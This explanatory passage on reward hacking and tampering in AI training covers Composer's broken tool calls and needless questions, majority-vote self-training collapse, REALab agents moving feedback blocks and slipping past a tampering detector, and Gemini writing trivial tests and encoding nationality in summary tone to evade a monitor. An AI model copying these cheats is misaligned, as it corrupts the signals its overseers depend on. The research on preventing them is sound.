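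In both of Composer's failures, the agent controlled whether a judgement of its work reached the training data, whereas the chatbots' failures depended on what users liked. The broken calls come close to tampering, because they kept failures out of the information that Cursor relied on. The clarifying questions are better described as gaming, because asking them is a legitimate part of the job and the reward function gave Composer too much incentive to ask them. Neither case shows any sign that Composer changed its users.

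### Whether real users make cheating harder

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argues that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheat just produces a higher score. Real users who are trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each cheat reveals a problem to fix. Cursor also reasons that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

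Some cheats are possible only in artificial tasks. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, partly on tasks that required it to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. The model once decoded a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no such file to find. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try out tricks there. Training on real work avoids that problem.

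Programmers can also check an agent's work by running the code, whereas ChatGPT's users often can't test advice about their lives. Programmers are unlikely to approve of code that doesn't run, but they may keep a faulty edit for weeks before noticing the fault, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour.

Cursor's own examples count against the stronger version of the claim. Composer could avoid a penalty by making broken calls because Cursor discarded the examples in which users might have shown their annoyance. It could also avoid one by asking questions, because the reward ignored edits that Composer never made. Users can't correct a model through a signal that leaves out their complaints. Cursor found the drop in editing through its own monitoring, and its engineers had to repair the reward by hand.

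ChatGPT's users exposed the flattering update within days by complaining in public, although the ratings and the trial had favoured it. Real users therefore make cheating easier to discover if a company also listens to feedback it doesn't train on. In Meta's case, live testing increased both hearts and needless goodbyes, and the researchers found the goodbyes by reading the replies.

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users checking back only every few hours to judge a finished result. That should make a broken tool call or an unnecessary question harder to hide, because the user will see that the work isn't done. But users will also see less of the work along the way. The company is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would learn from a much smaller group of people. These versions could better fit how that group works, but they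 could also learn which mistakes it tends to miss.

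## A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

Some methods compute the reward entirely from the model's own answers, without the outside reactions that Cursor's live training uses. Developers want such methods because correct answers are expensive to collect and may be unknown for problems that experts can't solve.

The most common method is majority voting. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a model on test questions without showing it the answers, an approach the paper calls *test-time reinforcement learning*. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning makes the matching answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

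This worked well for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths. Its accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a broader set of maths problems. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. An older method, in which the model grades its own work, also covers open-ended writing. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several replies to each instruction and score them, then trained it to prefer the replies it had scored highly. After three rounds, it beat many existing systems on a leaderboard for following instructions, and its grading had also improved. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods do poorly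 in maths.

### Sixty percent against forty

Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent of the time. With enough samples, A wins the vote and the average reward is 0.6. Training increases A's share until the model always gives that answer.

| | Average reward | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
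| After training | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |

The reward rises by the same amount whichever answer is right, so it gives no indication of whether the training helped.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how the shares change. If each round of training reached the best policy for the current label, it would multiply the odds of A against B by a fixed factor, just as preference training can amplify flattery. With a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, A's share would rise from 60 percent to 80, 92 and 97 percent over three rounds. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100 percent if the same answer keeps winning and every update increases its share.

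Each update treats the label as fixed, so training doesn't favour answers for their effect on later votes, just as a lender's retraining doesn't favour models for their effect on borrowers. But because the model is its own evaluator, every update still changes the evaluator.

Whether this helps depends on how often the majority is right at the start. If the model's answers split 60 to 40 on each of 100 questions and the majority is right on 80 of them, training raises accuracy from 56 to 80 percent. If the majority is right on only 30, accuracy falls from 46 to 30 percent.

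Majorities are often right because voting filters out scattered mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard result that if each answer is independently right more than half the time, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. At 60 percent accuracy, 25 answers produce a correct majority about 85 percent of the time. But if the model is systematically biased towards the wrong answer, extra votes only make the wrong label more certain.

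### Improvement beyond the first vote

On another maths competition, Zuo and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes. This could not have happened if training only sharpened each answer separately.

They offer two explanations. One is that the votes improve as the model does, and the other is a "lucky hit", in which a wrong label still gives most answers the right reward. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model gives 5 twice and eight other wrong answers once each. The label is then 5, but the eight other answers correctly earn 0. On AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the initial labels were right, yet 92 percent of the rewards were. A high percentage of correct rewards doesn't show that the model is being rewarded for correct answers, since 80 percent of the rewards in the example are correct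 and the only answers that earn anything are wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a more convincing explanation. Training adds up the updates from hundreds of questions and applies the total to the same parameters. In most of their measurements, a question's own update accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if the errors they add to the updates point in unrelated directions and cancel out.

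To test this, they started from correct rewards and flipped some of them. Flipping 20 percent at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. When they instead chose the flips by answer length, the update's similarity to the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. With 31 percent flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

This also lets the model correct mistakes on questions outside its training data. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

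Most of the benefit still came from sharpening. Across MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from training with correct answers. But it raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from training with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to do worst where mistakes recur across many questions, as with common misconceptions.

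### The same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for much longer. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on unseen competition problems as before training. On two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the peak of a model trained with correct answers.

On the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. Its replies had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

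Answering "0" to everything is optimal under this reward, since the model then always agrees with itself without solving anything. This is closer to a change in the evaluator than to ordinary gaming, because the votes that once favoured correct answers now favour "0".

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence, though the rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole reply led to very short replies, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Even with majority voting and the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

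Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 questions was stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. Test-time training usually involves few questions, which may be why it is relatively safe. Once all the answers to a question agree, they earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce.

### Why more questions can make collapse likelier

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why all the questions end up with the same answer. In its model, every question has two possible answers, and the questions share a parameter that shifts all of them towards the same one. Sharpening each question separately can't explain this, because it would leave different questions with different answers.

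With three votes per question, the average push towards an answer with share $p$ is

$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This push gets stronger as the share rises from 50 to about 79 percent. Suppose A has a 60 percent share on half the questions and B has a 60 percent share on the other half, so the pushes balance. If the shared parameter drifts slightly towards A, the first group moves to 61 percent A and the second to 59 percent B. The push towards A is now stronger than the push towards B, so the drift grows. Above about 79 percent, the push weakens as the share rises, so a small drift dies out.

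The outcome therefore depends on whether the questions settle on their own answers before the drift takes over. With $N$ questions, each gets only $1/N$ of the training, so settling takes longer as $N$ grows. The shared parameter receives the pushes from all of them, and its drift grows at the same speed however many there are. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(p)\right]},$$

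where $\lambda$ is the influence of the shared parameter on each question and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. For questions that start at 60 percent and $\lambda = 0.1$, this gives about 370 questions. In the simulations, the threshold was 189 when questions started at about 54 percent and 8,740 when they started at about 75 percent, so less confident models collapse sooner.

Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. It never collapsed when its design ruled out a shared push towards one answer, and it collapsed again when Ding restored that push. But the formula is not a reliable safety limit, because one confident network that was safe according to the formula collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding has not tested the theory on pretrained language models.

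This only appears to conflict with the finding that combining many questions cancels out errors. Shared parameters strengthen whatever the questions have in common, which can be sound reasoning or a bias towards one answer. Wilson and colleagues also studied only the first 20 or so steps, and even in those steps the errors built up slightly faster than they would by chance alone.

### Delaying the collapse

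The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems were enough to identify when performance peaked. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also prevented collapse for three passes through the data, even when they defined "easy" by how strongly the model agreed with itself. This fits Ding's theory, since questions the model answers confidently are more resistant to a shared drift.

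They also tried taking all the labels from the original model and never updating them. Some of these labels are wrong, but they don't depend on the model being trained. Training became much more stable and worked about as well as it did with updated labels. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the useful update. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but improve the model less.

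*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that voting accuracy stayed stable when answers to a question were checked against answers to a rephrased version of it, whereas accuracy under plain majority voting declined sharply. An answer that depends on the question's exact wording is less likely to win both votes, but a model that answers "0" to every question would still pass the check.

In Ding's network, a bonus for varied answers kept the answers from becoming identical, but accuracy still fell to chance. This happened because the network settled on a different arbitrary rule that produced a balanced mix of answers.

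The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting produced lasting improvement only in models with extra maths training. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. Llama 3.2 3B benefited after first learning from worked reasoning, but not after learning from final solutions alone.

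He and colleagues use the collapse as a diagnostic. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. The test needs no correct answers and used less than a fifth as much text generation as the full training.

### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

Suppose B is right in the original example and a program can verify it. The average reward now starts at 0.4, and training increases B's share until both reward and accuracy reach 100 percent. The model's preference for A affects how often it gives the right answer but not the reward for that answer.

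Many tasks allow such checks because verifying a solution is easier than finding one. Running a program against tests takes moments, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a proof that took years to find. Neither check gets easier to pass as the model grows more confident, so He and colleagues expect rewards based on these checks to support much longer training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines voting with a tool that checks the candidate answers, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

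He and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, the number puzzle Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, which only required checking some arithmetic. Rewarding these judgments worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered. Results still depended on the judge, since a model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

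Models can still game a weak set of tests, or tamper with a sound one if they can access the scoring code. A model also can't learn an answer from these checks if it never produces that answer, because none of its attempts earns a reward. And for much of what people ask chatbots, such as advice about a career or a quarrel, no program can check the reply.

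## Training methods that cut the link from action to rating

When no program can check an agent's work, a person or a trained model has to rate it, and the agent may be able to influence the rating. Some training methods leave the agent able to influence the rater but try to remove the reward for doing so. Each method cuts a different arrow in the causal influence diagram.

### Rating an action the agent did not choose to take

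*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses *approval*, a rating of a single action that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent needs a horizon of only one step. But the agent can still gain from an action that raises its own rating.

*Decoupled approval* separates the action from the rating:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, one to carry out and one to ask about.
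2. It carries out one and asks the rater about the other.
3. Training uses the rating to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives at that step. If the agent is equally likely to take either action, it tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so the average rating for each action rises by 5.

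| Action | Deserved rating | Rating in ordinary training | Average rating in decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Tampering scores 9 points higher than work under ordinary training but 1 point lower under decoupled training, which matches the true difference. If the agent tampered 90 percent of the time, the decoupled averages would be 10 for work and 9 for tampering, so the difference would still be 1.

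To see why this works in general, let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(k)$ the rating it deserves and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average policy-gradient update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws its two actions independently. The second factor of this product is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

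For this to work, the rater only has to give a useless action a low rating when the agent asks about it, and doesn't have to detect tampering. However, the rater must judge actions without seeing their results, which is harder than rating what the agent has just done.

### Corruption that follows the question or lasts

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it specifically raises ratings of itself. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks for a rating of tampering. If the agent tampers a fraction $q$ of the time, the average rating is 1 for work and $10q$ for tampering. Training then favours work only if the agent tampers less than 10 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that decoupling can still give some guarantee when such actions are rare enough.

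A lasting change to the rater's standards can remove even this protection. If one act of tampering permanently convinces the rater that tampering deserves a 10, the rater will give it a 10 whenever asked about it, even while the agent is working honestly. Decoupling would not have helped Bob after his conversion, because he would have approved of conspiracy theories whatever the system was doing at the time.

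Tampering that raises all ratings equally can also mislead training if the algorithm combines ratings from different periods. Suppose the agent tampers 90 percent of the time in one period and 10 percent of the time in another of equal length. Suppose it also asks about each action as often as it takes that action.

| Period | Average rating of work | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% tampering | 10 | 9 |
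| 10% tampering | 2 | 1 |
| Both combined | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Work has a higher average rating than tampering in each period but a much lower one overall, because the agent asks most of its questions about tampering when ratings are inflated. Q-learning is vulnerable to this error because it keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Giving more weight to ratings of actions the agent seldom asks about corrects the error, and changes the combined averages in this example to 6 for work and 5 for tampering.

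Uesato and colleagues ran each version of Q-learning 100 times on a simple problem with the same ratings for work and tampering. Decoupled Q-learning with the correction favoured work at least 80 percent of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and ordinary Q-learning on approval never did.

### Apples and movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test agents that can physically interfere with their feedback. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's reward or rating, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every reading from then on.

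The agent's task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones before unlocking the door.

Uesato and colleagues compared several training methods on this task. For the approval-based methods, the rater was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards and did not penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

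| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

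The ordinary agent ignored the apples and carried the blocks around. The agents trained on approval without decoupling mostly collected apples, but tampered when they passed close to a block. Because their horizon was one step, they had no reason to look for a block but could gain by moving one within reach.

Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate roughly measures accidental contact. The decoupled policy-gradient agent's rate was no higher.

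The tampering detector was less successful. It had caught every new case of tampering by an ordinary agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

These results suggest that decoupling can help even when the proof's conditions are not met, since tampering in REALab does not always affect every rating equally. But each result averages only two training runs. The approval-based agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps with a rater that already knew how to do the task. People could not supply that many ratings, although Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

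### Leaving the rater out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method for agents that plan many steps ahead. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political views. The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

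where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$. Everything else responds to the agent's actual choice.

Suppose the delicate part is the teacher's opinion of the pupil. The pupil can still raise their score by writing a better essay, but not by bringing the teacher apples, because the calculation uses the opinion the teacher would have had without them.

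In another example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed in the calculation, pushing seems to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

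The method removes only the agent's incentive to change the delicate part, so the agent can still adapt when that part changes. For example, if one of its random moves knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path.

Designers can estimate how the delicate part would have developed by simulating a policy they trust, applying a rule for how that part normally changes, or assuming it stays as it is now. Counterfactual rewards and designs based on the current reward function are special cases of this method. Designers must identify what is delicate and predict how it would have developed, but they don't have to decide which political views are best. Experiments alone are not enough to make this prediction over several time steps, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions.

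The method also requires the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that the agent's side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful when the agent isn't rewarded for them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built, treating users' interests as delicate but letting the recommender earn reward by making users more loyal.

The new objective slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15 percent to training time. But removing the incentive did not stop the change, because in this simulation every recommendation, even a random one, shifts users' interests.

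### One step at a time

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, combines a short horizon with an overseer who looks further ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to maximise

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

at each step $i$. Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. With a horizon of one step, the agent has no incentive to prepare its evaluator in advance. The approval term supplies the foresight that a short horizon lacks, as when a recommender chooses clickbait.

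MONA rates the action the agent takes, so the agent can still gain by making a bad action look promising. Decoupled approval addresses this weakness more directly when its assumptions hold.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on the share of these tests it passed, so Gemini could influence how strictly its program was judged.

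After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to exploit this. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary training achieved higher measured reward, but MONA did better on separate tests that the model had not written.

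The programming setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA also wouldn't stop a model from writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests, because that takes only one step.

In the loan setting, the model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

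The model given ordinary training exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom it should reject according to the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and this change made little difference to its performance.

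The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the original researchers' data, with the following results.

| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
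|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

This was a best case for MONA because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added random errors to the approval in other experiments, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a longer horizon made cheating more likely. MONA also worked on an agent that cheated every time at the start of training, so it does more than steer agents away from discovering how to cheat.

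### What the overseer has to foresee

These methods protect the rating by limiting what the agent can learn from its results, and they make different demands on people.

| Method | Link it cuts | What people must judge | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | From the action taken to the rating used in training | The long-term value of an action, without seeing its results | Learning from how its own actions turn out |
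| Path-specific objectives | From the action to the reward through the rater or another delicate part | What is delicate, and how it would develop by default | Reward for changing the delicate part, even when people would welcome the change |
| MONA | From the action to the rewards for later steps | Whether a step is promising, before seeing its results | Good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise |

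MONA would sacrifice the most performance where machines can find strategies that people don't understand. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

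Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if its approval is perfect. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more reward, though some of that may come from cheating. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on monitoring for current systems, but expected monitoring to become inadequate as AI became more capable.

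Basing approval on actual results can recover some of the lost performance, but it can also bring the cheating back. In the loan setting, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and they based approval on whether that decision was right. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because a negative tone made the frozen copy more likely to reject the application. If the overseer always waits for the final result and rewards that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

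Giving the overseer expert help can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who sets approval using a prediction market's forecast of how much reward a summary will lead to. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly approve of the cheating.

Heath tested a more practical source of approval in Camera Dropbox. Two models learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and the agent's reward was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to short training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. The lack of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe,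 because an agent that can rarely push one box into the hole may not yet be able to block the camera and push in two.
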